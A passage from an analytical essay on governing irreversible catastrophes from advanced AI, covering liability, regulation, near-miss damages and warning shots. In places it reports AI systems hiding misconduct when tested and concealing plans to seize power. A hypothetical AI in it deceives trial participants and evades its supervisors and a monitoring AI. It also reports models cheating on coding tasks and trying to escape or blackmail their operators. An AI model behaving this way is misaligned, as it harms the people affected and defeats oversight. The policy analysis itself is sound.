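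With AI in particular, small failures may not teach developers enough to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might not get the unlimited retries that engineers usually have. Methods that control weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, and a system planning to seize power might hide its plan until it was ready. He points out that the latest AI systems usually recognise when someone is testing them and may try to hide their misconduct. If he is right, a developer could find and fix many small failures and still be unprepared for a catastrophic one. He therefore concludes that international law should prohibit further increases in AI capability.

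Preparation can also affect whether people get a second chance. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) opens with Viking 1, one of two probes that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s for about a billion dollars. After six years on the surface, its battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it, but the engineers had foreseen the need to deal with problems after launch. In 1982, however, a command meant to help the battery overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna, and NASA lost contact. Governance can require similar preparations on Earth, for example by obliging an operator to keep a way of shutting a system down. Such a rule can make an otherwise irreversible failure reversible, but only if the preparations work when needed.

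### When governance depends on a technical solution

A different argument against governance is that laws cannot succeed until engineers know how to make the dangerous thing safe. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2022 comment on Kulveit and Leech's *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022). Kulveit and Leech thought that the problem of aligning an AI with its developers would interact strongly with other problems, such as those in politics. Yudkowsky replied that aligning a single AI with its developers was hugely more difficult and more lethal than any of the other problems, and that the skills needed for politics were mostly unrelated to it. He said that governance could not possibly work without a technical solution, which nobody had.

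Despite his grim outlook, Yudkowsky did not call governance worthless. He allowed that it might be useful to get governance into better shape to handle a "technical miracle" if one came. When asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether his outlook was due mainly to technical or to social difficulties, he said technical.

Suppose avoiding catastrophe requires both a technical solution found in time and governance good enough to make every dangerous developer use it. If the chances of these are T and G, and the two are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is T × G. If T is 5 per cent and G is 20 per cent (both figures are invented), that chance is 1 per cent. Adding 10 percentage points to T raises it to 3 per cent, while adding 10 to G raises it only to 1.5 per cent. Somebody who could achieve either improvement with the same effort should therefore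 work on the technical problem first.

This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't make governance worthless unless T is exactly zero. Likewise, if G is zero, a perfect technical solution saves nobody, because some developer will ignore it. People on each side may be relying on the other. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who assume that AI companies have their systems under control and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix the problem. It cites Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally.

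Governance can also raise T by giving researchers more time. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article for *TIME*, proposed a moratorium on large training runs, backed by international agreements and the tracking of chips. He thought a solution was possible but would take decades to find. If a moratorium raised T from 5 to 15 per cent, it would triple the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the example above, even with G unchanged. The gain depends on researchers making progress during the pause, and a pause that developers secretly evade might give them very little extra time.

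How much time oversight could gain also depends on how AI develops. In reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 comment, one participant argued that capabilities mostly grow continuously, so developers who got some things right in oversight and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI system) could slow down before reaching the lethal stage. The participant also expected politics to look very different by then. If capabilities instead jump from harmless to lethal, regulators may have no dangerous but manageable stage in which to intervene, and a limit has to come well before the jump. Another participant doubted that the real disagreement was about whether growth is continuous or sudden. Either way, the possibility of a sudden jump is a reason to prefer rules that stop development early over rules that take effect only after trouble appears.

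Governance can also work without a technical solution, by forbidding the dangerous activity. This is impossible for hazards such as asteroids. An agreement about which country will deflect an asteroid is of little use if no country has a suitable spacecraft, so the claim that governance depends on a technical solution is largely right in this case. But a virus that only a laboratory could make, or an AI that only a large company could train, poses no threat if nobody makes it. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development. Its main proposal for avoiding this is not to build superintelligence.

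A ban adds a way to avoid catastrophe that does not depend on T. In the invented example, if governments had even a 3 per cent chance of agreeing to a ban that held, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent. But a ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, so technical research under the ban would still be very valuable.

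*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes a treaty under which states would gather the expensive specialised chips needed to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. These restrictions would have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all the others. If a state built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other, without waiting for a technical defence against the bomb. The precedent shows that rivals can cooperate out of fear, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree not to build a technology that each still hoped to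 profit from.

Yudkowsky has partly reversed his view of politics, though his view of the technical problem seems not to have changed. In 2022 he thought that anyone who proposed getting major governments on board was either ignorant of political reality or merely moralising. In the 2026 essay he recounts that, when asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he objected that an AI could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The proposal's backers later added a restriction on exporting chips. He writes that he was amazed, and that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than he had once believed. His pessimism in 2022 therefore rested partly on a forecast about governments, and new evidence about them could change it.

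Yudkowsky also holds that half-measures achieve almost nothing. He says that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. If he is right, a modest national law has little direct value. It may still be valuable as a step towards a treaty, in which case its worth is the amount by which it raises the chance of the treaty, multiplied by the treaty's worth.

*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* questions whether such a ban is achievable. It argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, particularly as it considers the risks neither imminent nor probable. It also argues that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that no country could verify what researchers were doing in another. The first objection applies to rules aimed at particular lines of research, and much less to a cap on computing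 power. Verification depends on the technology. Bostrom warned in 2002 that dangerous nanotechnology could be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no rare isotopes or large, easily identified plants. AI that needs huge numbers of specialised chips is closer to the nuclear case, though it would become harder to police if developers learned to manage with far fewer. The chapter proposes subsidising AI that poses no existential threat instead, but a public subsidy is also a policy that some institution has to design and oversee.

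*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a widespread belief that neither treaties nor national regulation of AI can happen. It replies that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all passed laws governing AI within three years. Those laws are enough to show that states can regulate AI, but they are much weaker evidence that states could agree to stop building the most powerful systems, which would require them to give up far more.

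### If catastrophe is certain

A fatalist claims that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. If that is true, no treaty, vaccine, bunker or breakthrough in alignment research can change its probability. Fatalism therefore cannot be a reason to prefer prevention to governance. If anything, it is a reason to favour everyday governance, since running hospitals and settling disputes would still improve life in the time that remained.

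Extinction can be certain without its date being fixed. The laws of physics make humanity's end inevitable, but nobody concludes that it makes no difference whether it comes next year or in a billion years. In a world of eight billion people, a one-year delay would add eight billion years of life. A fatalist who dismisses governance must therefore also claim that nothing people do can affect the timing.

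Few people seem to hold a view this strong. More often they think the catastrophe will very probably happen because governments will fail to act, which is different from thinking it would happen even if they acted. Suppose a forecaster believes that an effective treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 99 to 20 per cent, but gives governments only a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to one. Her overall estimate of the chance of extinction is about 98 per cent. A campaign that doubled the chance of agreement would lower that estimate by only about 0.8 percentage points, but in expectation it would save more than 60 million of the eight billion people alive today.

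MIRI may hold a position of this sort. A commentator on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, who does not speak for the institute, says MIRI puts the chance of doom at around 99 per cent, and at first finds it strange that it still campaigns to stop the research. The commentator thinks MIRI expects the campaign to fail but considers every other strategy worse. These views are consistent, because the choice of policy depends on how much each option improves the odds, however bad they are to begin with.

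Confidence this high also needs strong support. Bostrom writes that the mathematician John von Neumann, a key architect of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Von Neumann died in 1957, and no nuclear war has happened since. His forecast had no date, so it could still come true, but anyone who had given up on arms control because of it would have made a serious mistake. A Lawfare review of the book on AI that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that the book's central thesis is unproven and that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions.

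A person who says that catastrophe is certain unless engineers solve the technical problem is not a fatalist, because they believe that human effort can change the outcome. They should therefore also estimate how much a law, a treaty or a pause would change it.

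## Laws and penalties that have to work before the harm

A penalty that comes after a harm can still help prevent it. A driver who expects to pay for any injury she causes has a reason to slow down now, and the penalty has worked if she never hits anyone. *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (Logue, 2016) observes that all regulation takes effect, in a sense, when people decide how to act. A law is therefore not useless against a catastrophe just because its penalties come afterwards.

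Before-the-fact rules, such as licences and speed limits, constrain conduct before harm occurs. After-the-fact rules impose penalties or require compensation once it has occurred. The main example is liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured. Both kinds of rule can prevent harm, but liability does so only if the people taking the risk expect that somebody will be able to make them pay.

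### Harms too large to pay for

Logue imagines a company whose product has a one in 100,000 chance per unit of exploding and doing $10 million of harm. If the company has at least $10 million, its expected liability is $100 per unit. If it has only $2 million, its expected liability is $20 per unit, because it cannot lose more than it has. A tax of $100 per unit would cost a rich company and a poor one the same.

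Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything a court might order it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how such parties behave. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. In a related model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, calculates the liability a party expects as

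p × q × min(H, A)

where p is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that a victim sues if there is one, H is the harm, and A is the party's assets. The party pays whichever is smaller, the harm or its assets.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, and is certain to be sued successfully if the harm occurs. The expected harm is $1 billion. The firm can pay no more than its $10 billion in assets, so its expected liability is $10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm it should take into account. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, its expected liability would still be $10 million.

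The firm will therefore take too little care. A safety measure that cost $50 million and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $5 million in expected liability. The firm will also take on projects it should avoid. It will go ahead with the risky project for a profit of $200 million, although the expected harm is five times that amount. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

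Shavell shows that judgment-proof firms have a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required, so enough care lets it escape liability altogether. If courts treated the safety measure in the example as part of reasonable care, installing it would save the firm the whole $10 million, which is twice what it would save under strict liability but far less than the $50 million the measure costs.

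If the catastrophe would kill everyone, q is zero, and so is expected liability, however rich the firm is. The same is true of a takeover that abolishes the courts or puts them under the control of the people who caused it. Facing extinction, the firm's owners would still have a reason to be careful, since they would die too. But they might consider only their own lives and not eight billion others, or might underestimate the risk, and liability would not correct either mistake.

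Compulsory insurance can close part of the gap. At a fair price, $1 trillion of cover would cost the firm about $1 billion, so the firm would pay for the whole expected harm before starting the activity. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured firm no longer risks even its own assets. In his example, an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections or staff training that its insurer could not monitor.

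The insurer also has to be able to pay. If an insurer with $50 billion sells a $1 trillion policy, the judgment-proof problem mostly moves from the firm to the insurer. Extinction is a harder case because the insurer would never have to pay a claim, so it has no financial reason to charge for the risk.

Shavell discusses several other remedies. A law could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, though this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. It could make a parent company liable for its subsidiary. Criminal penalties might deter managers who have little money to lose but could still go to prison. All of these help with large accidents that leave a working legal system. Only the asset requirement applies before the harm, and a company that meets it still has no financial reason to fear a lawsuit if the catastrophe would leave nobody able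 to sue.

### When to regulate instead

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether society should control a risk through liability or through direct regulation:

- whether private parties or public authorities know more about the risk;
- whether the people responsible could pay for the harm;
- whether they would face a lawsuit;
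- what each system costs to administer.

Liability works well when firms know more than officials, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It can also be cheaper. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a liability system has administrative costs only when harm occurs, while regulators usually have to work either way. Regulation is better when firms could not pay for the harm or might never be sued, and both conditions hold for an irreversible catastrophe that leaves no courts.

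Liability may still have an advantage where firms know more about their risks than regulators do. AI developers, for instance, generally know more about their own systems than officials do. In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator that cannot tell how much harm each firm might do has to set one standard for everyone, and the best standard is the one that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little.

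Adding liability to regulation can correct this, because it gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator can then set a lower standard. But if firms have few assets relative to the harm, or are unlikely to be sued, the threat of liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, and regulation alone works just as well. A firm that could pay for only 1 per cent of a catastrophe may well be in this position, though liability could still make it more careful about smaller accidents.

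*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle, 2015) argues that scholars have been too ready to favour after-the-fact incentives. Their main reason was that governments know much more once the harm has happened. Galle replies that waiting has its own drawbacks, which can be prohibitive when the risk comes from limited-liability firms, whose owners can lose no more than they invested. The Regulatory Review's summary of the article gives three ways in which a later penalty can become less effective. A company with $10 million treats penalties of $11 million and $100 million alike. Its managers may expect to leave before the penalty arrives. The company may also lobby officials or legislators to reduce the penalty, particularly if the company is so large that punishing it would damage the economy.

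Logue doubts there was ever a consensus for after-the-fact rules, and thinks the best policy often combines them with rules that apply before the harm. He sees a relatively strong case for later penalties when a firm is sophisticated, knows more about its risks than the government does, and can pay for the harm. No firm could pay for the largest catastrophes, so his argument gives little support to using later penalties for them.

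A government that acted beforehand could charge the firm in the example $1 billion for running the risk. The firm could afford the charge, but it would cancel a project worth only $200 million. Officials would have to know, however, that the risk was 1 in 1,000. If they thought it was 1 in 10,000, they would charge $100 million and the project would go ahead. According to The Regulatory Review, Galle suggests that officials could sort harms into two or three rough categories instead of estimating each one exactly, and that accurate sorting might remove up to 90 per cent of the inefficiency. That estimate comes from mathematical simulations, which do not show that officials could accurately sort firms by their chance of causing something that has never happened.

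Officials could also order the firm to install the $50 million safety measure and threaten a $100 million fine if it refused. The threat would work because the firm could pay the fine and a court could impose it before any harm occurred. But as Shavell points out, a firm that follows safety rules does not have to pay for the risk that remains. This firm would comply, keep $150 million of its profit, and leave the world with $500 million of expected harm. To stop the project, the regulator would need the power to refuse a licence as well as to set standards.

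### Charging for a near miss

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, but some catastrophes would leave nobody able to collect it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes that courts award damages after a near miss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests the result could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay compensation for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

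He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

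Weil's figure makes the developer pay for the whole expected harm once the near miss has happened. But if the developer puts the chance of a near miss at 10 per cent before deployment, it expects to pay only $200 million. The general correction for offenders who sometimes escape liability, given in Shavell's 2008 article, is to divide the harm by the chance that a court will hold them liable. For a near miss, the court would divide the expected harm of the catastrophe by the chance of the near miss.

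The firm with $10 billion in assets was running a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion. If its project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a near miss, the award has to be $10 billion to match the expected harm. That is the most the firm can pay, leaving aside compensation for the people actually hurt. If the chance is 1 per cent, the award has to be $100 billion, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. This is a tenth of the expected harm, though it is also ten times the firm's expected liability under ordinary rules.

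More generally, the method charges a firm in full only if the chance of a near miss is at least the expected harm divided by the firm's assets. That condition is hard to meet when the harm is extinction. If a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, eight billion lives would come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Even if a near miss were certain, a firm with $10 billion could pay in full only for a risk of extinction below about one in eight million. Above that level, any near miss would bankrupt it. The threat of bankruptcy is a strong reason for caution, but it is the same whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in a hundred, so the firm would gain nothing financially by reducing the larger risk to the smaller unless doing so also made a near miss less likely.

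American law would have to change before courts could do this. Punitive damages normally require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to find in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make the change and that legislatures could make it faster.

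A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it decided that the risk in the clinical trial was 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing the risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator deciding in advance because it would have seen how the system failed. He is right that regulators cannot avoid the problem, but a regulator who orders a cheap precaution needs to know only that the risk is large enough to justify it, while a jury's estimate directly determines the size of the award.

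A more serious objection is that the near misses may not happen. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce any. The method depends on what developers expect, and a firm that foresees no near misses has no penalty to avoid. If advanced AI concealed its dangers, as Yudkowsky fears, developers would have no near misses to expect. Weil doubts there are strong reasons to expect a lack of near misses, but he gives no estimate.

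Firms might also suppress near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the firm in the example has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that would make it pay $10 billion, and can spend $100 million on removing the kinds of small failure that lead to lawsuits. If this cuts the chance of a near miss to 1 per cent, the firm's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million. After the $100 million it spent, the firm is $800 million better off, but the risk of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000. The public may even be worse off, because it has lost the warning a near miss would have given.

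Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little about large ones. He therefore proposes tying the size of the punitive award to how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. This would weaken the incentive to hide symptoms, but the jury would have to estimate another difficult quantity.

### Central or subsidiary

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gives tort law an important but subsidiary role. Tort law would fill the gap until legislators regulate the most capable AI systems, and would supplement regulation afterwards. If van der Merwe and his colleagues had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

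One of their reasons is that liability relies on each company's own judgment of its risks. The companies most eager to go ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and an overconfident company will also underestimate what it might have to pay. A mandatory precaution applies whatever the company believes. They add that victims may struggle to prove which system hurt them, that cases can take years, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms. Fear of lawsuits might also discourage a company from investigating its models' dangers, since its records could later help a plaintiff. They suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document the risks.

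Weil responds to the point about overconfidence by proposing to require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk could not deploy the system. He concedes that this is partly before-the-fact regulation. Van der Merwe and his co-authors also consider compulsory insurance, but warn that insurers usually want a cap on what they might pay and may be unable to insure unprecedented catastrophes.

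Weil's best argument is that a company that expects to pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for new safety methods. Regulators can require established practices, but none of these makes an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and a company that only has to follow rules can stop once it has complied. He prefers strict liability for this reason, even though Shavell's analysis favours negligence for firms that cannot pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil opposes copying it for AI because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

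The argument about innovation is strong for harms that a company could pay for but much weaker for extinction, because the incentive to look for better methods depends on the same near misses and limited assets as the rest of the proposal. Weil says that no rules short of a global ban on developing models beyond some level of capability could ensure the safety of such systems. He also accepts that liability has little influence on governments, does not pay for safety research that everyone can use, and may push developers to move abroad. Tort law could therefore be central to governing ordinary AI accidents but play only a secondary role in preventing an irreversible catastrophe.

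### A threat that would be pointless to carry out

Nuclear deterrence is a harder case, because carrying out the threat might do no good. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered situations where a country can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many innocent people and bring nobody back. Kavka argued that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though it would be wrong to act on it.

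Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that without the threat there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, so the expected loss is 10 million lives. With the threat, the chance of attack falls to 1 per cent, but an attack would now lead to retaliation that kills another 100 million. The expected loss is 2 million. Making the threat saves 8 million lives in expectation, although carrying it out would save none. (The threat has dangers of its own. If it also created a 4 per cent chance of an accidental war that killed 200 million, the whole gain would disappear.)

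This is a counterexample to the claim that a policy brings no benefit unless it can change the outcome after the fact, because the benefit of a retaliation policy comes before the attack, through what the enemy expects. Kavka also thought such a policy could be difficult to adopt, since a rational and morally good leader may be unable to sincerely intend to retaliate if she knows she would have decisive reasons not to. She might have to bluff, hand the decision to someone less scrupulous, or change her character, and an enemy who understood her reasons might not believe her threat.

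Governments face a milder form of this problem when they threaten companies. Logue, following Galle, calls it time inconsistency. A government may sincerely plan to impose a penalty but later find it politically very difficult to do so. Punishing a company after a disaster at least warns other companies. The government can make its threat more credible by collecting the money in advance, through a tax or a deposit that the company forfeits if something goes wrong.

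Kavka's argument does not support threatening a fine after human extinction. Retaliation after a nuclear attack may be pointless, but a surviving submarine crew could still carry it out. Nobody could collect a fine after extinction, and everyone knows this in advance, so the threat deters no one. A permanent dictatorship falls between these two cases. The threat of prosecution can deter people from attempting a coup because they might fail and face a court, but nobody could carry it out if they succeeded permanently. A law against seizing power therefore has to work by punishing plots and failed attempts.

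### When current AI rules take effect

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three ways the law can make AI developers more careful. It can require safety practices, penalise developers that do not follow them, and make developers pay for harm. A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule before any harm occurs, so fines can be used even when the harm would leave no regulator to impose them. Several recent AI rules rely on such requirements and penalties.

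The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these providers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Even if it saw only a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined the full amount, its expected fine would be €60 million, several times the expected liability of the firm in the earlier example. The power to order a withdrawal may matter more, because it can remove the danger as well as punish the provider.

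The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include some software used in hiring.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have to register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are tiny amounts for a company with billions of dollars. The Act's value against a catastrophe therefore depends mostly on what officials do with the information. The reporting duty could discourage companies from hiding near misses, since concealing an incident would break the law even if nobody sued.

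A published safety plan achieves little if the company does not follow it. Illinois SB 315 addresses this through audits, which can find violations of the plan before they cause harm. An audit's usefulness depends on whether the auditor is independent, what the company has to show, and whether anyone can stop a deployment after a bad report.

Companies have also made rules for themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge in a new version of its safety policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge applied before any harm occurred, so in principle it could have helped prevent an irreversible catastrophe. But Anthropic could change it alone, just when it became harder to keep. Pausing alone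 may also do little good if competitors carry on, so the company's reason for dropping the pledge has some merit. A law that required its competitors to pause under the same conditions would remove that reason, and no single company could repeal it.

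## Whether societies get warnings and act on them

Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, as Bostrom points out, so people have to base rules for preventing one on lesser events. These events help only if they happen before the irreversible one, resemble it closely enough for people to learn the right lesson, and lead people to act. If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, a society would learn in time in only one case out of eight.

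### Errors that end the trials

In *Risk and Culture*, written with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, and later in *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by trying things and learning from their mistakes, so a society that tries fewer things leaves more of its errors uncorrected. He called the alternative "trial without error", which means taking no action until its outcome is known. Taken literally, this would forbid everything. A milder version only makes new things more expensive to try, but existing hazards then continue to do harm that new methods might have reduced. Wildavsky and Douglas also warned that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to handling it.

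A society cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake it does not survive. Suppose each new technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a society tries a hundred of them. Its chance of surviving all hundred is about 37 per cent, and trial and error would not lower the risk along the way.

Refusing all hundred technologies could also be fatal. A society that gave up on rockets because the early ones exploded would have no way to deflect an asteroid. Wildavsky's argument therefore still has force when the stakes are existential, but it works best where mistakes are small and frequent and one mistake does not set off others. A regulator can sometimes create those conditions, for example by requiring a developer to try a new technology in one place before using it everywhere. Such a rule allows trial and error to continue while limiting the damage from any one error, but it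 doesn't help with a hazard that cannot occur on a small scale.

### What survivors can count

Wildavsky and Douglas wrote that the ability to learn from errors had done more to preserve the species than efforts to keep conditions under control. That may be true, but a species that had made a fatal error would have no one left to write about it. Any record of disasters compiled by survivors has the same problem.

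Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of suffering a certain disaster in a given century, and the disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets suffer it, and about 450 of those lose all their people. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50 have a record of the disaster. If historians pooled the records from all 550, they would put the chance of the disaster at about 9 per cent instead of 50. They would also find that people had survived every recorded case, and might conclude that the disaster never kills everyone.

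In general, if p is the chance of the disaster and q is the chance that it kills everyone, the share of surviving planets that have it on record is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If the disaster never kills everyone, q is zero and the share is p, so the record is accurate. If it always kills everyone, the share is zero however large p is. A record with no past disasters is therefore good evidence that floods are rare, but poor evidence that extinction is unlikely.

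The danger may still be low, since historians on a very safe planet would also have a clean record. Philosophers disagree about whether the mere fact of being alive counts as evidence of safety. People can reduce the problem by looking for evidence that would exist whether or not they had survived, such as the Moon's craters, which show how often large objects have struck it. Nuclear war and advanced AI have no such record, so near misses matter more for them.

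### Safety measures that postpone the first failure

A society might also lose its early warnings by being careful. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk would get her higher but would not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

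- AI will certainly have a serious failure, which they suggest defining as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the premises are hard to reject but the conclusion is hard to believe. They do not extend the argument to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

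They give several reasons for thinking that failure is unavoidable. Every safeguard ultimately depends on fallible people or devices. Safety also becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as smaller targets are harder to hit with a dart, while doing damage takes no precision. And if safety and danger grew at the same pace, even a short lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain within any particular period. If the chance of failure were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be under 10 per cent.

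Removing the certainty does not defeat the argument, however. Suppose that without safeguards AI fails early, kills 10,000 people and never does anything worse. With safeguards, there is a 99 per cent chance of no failure and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all eight billion people. Expected deaths are 10,000 without safeguards and 80 million with them. The comparison depends on AI never doing anything worse after the early failure. Unlike the climber, who stops climbing when she falls, AI developers may repair the fault and carry on. If they do, withholding safeguards adds an early disaster and may not prevent the later one.

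Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will happen whatever people do, and that losing the village might lead the town to improve its security. Losing the village would save lives on balance only if it prevented more than 2,000 expected deaths in the town and the city, which would require the chance of losing both to fall by about half a percentage point.

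That is a small change, so the argument requires only a modest response to the first disaster. But it does require some response, and there must also be no less harmful way to learn the same lesson. Some safety measures provide warnings, such as monitoring that reveals a fault before it kills anyone. Others both make failure less likely and limit the damage if it happens. Cappelen and colleagues compare these to handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber up and give her something to grab as she falls, and they accept that providing handles could be a great idea.

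The argument by Cappelen and colleagues counts against measures that let developers build more powerful systems before anything goes wrong, or that make AI look safe enough to attract more money. It does not count against limiting how powerful the systems may become, since a limit would reduce the damage a failure could do. They mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences for policy. If they are right, some technical safety work loses its value and these forms of governance become more valuable.

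### Warnings that teach the wrong lesson

People may learn little about a coming catastrophe from the accidents that precede it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this about AI in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could easily blame something other than the race to build stronger ones.

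Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick. The disaster would then speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

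Yudkowsky and Soares also expect warnings to come in small steps that are easy to get used to, because the harm an AI does will not grow in proportion to its capability. By August 2025, when they were writing, models had cheated on coding problems and, in laboratory tests, had tried to escape or blackmail their operators. They describe the public reaction as a collective shrug, partly because the models did these things only some of the time and in contrived situations. People who have already heard about several failed escapes pay little attention to a slightly more competent attempt.

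Even people who take a warning seriously may not know how to use it. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers, by contrast, usually respond to a system's misbehaviour by retraining it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

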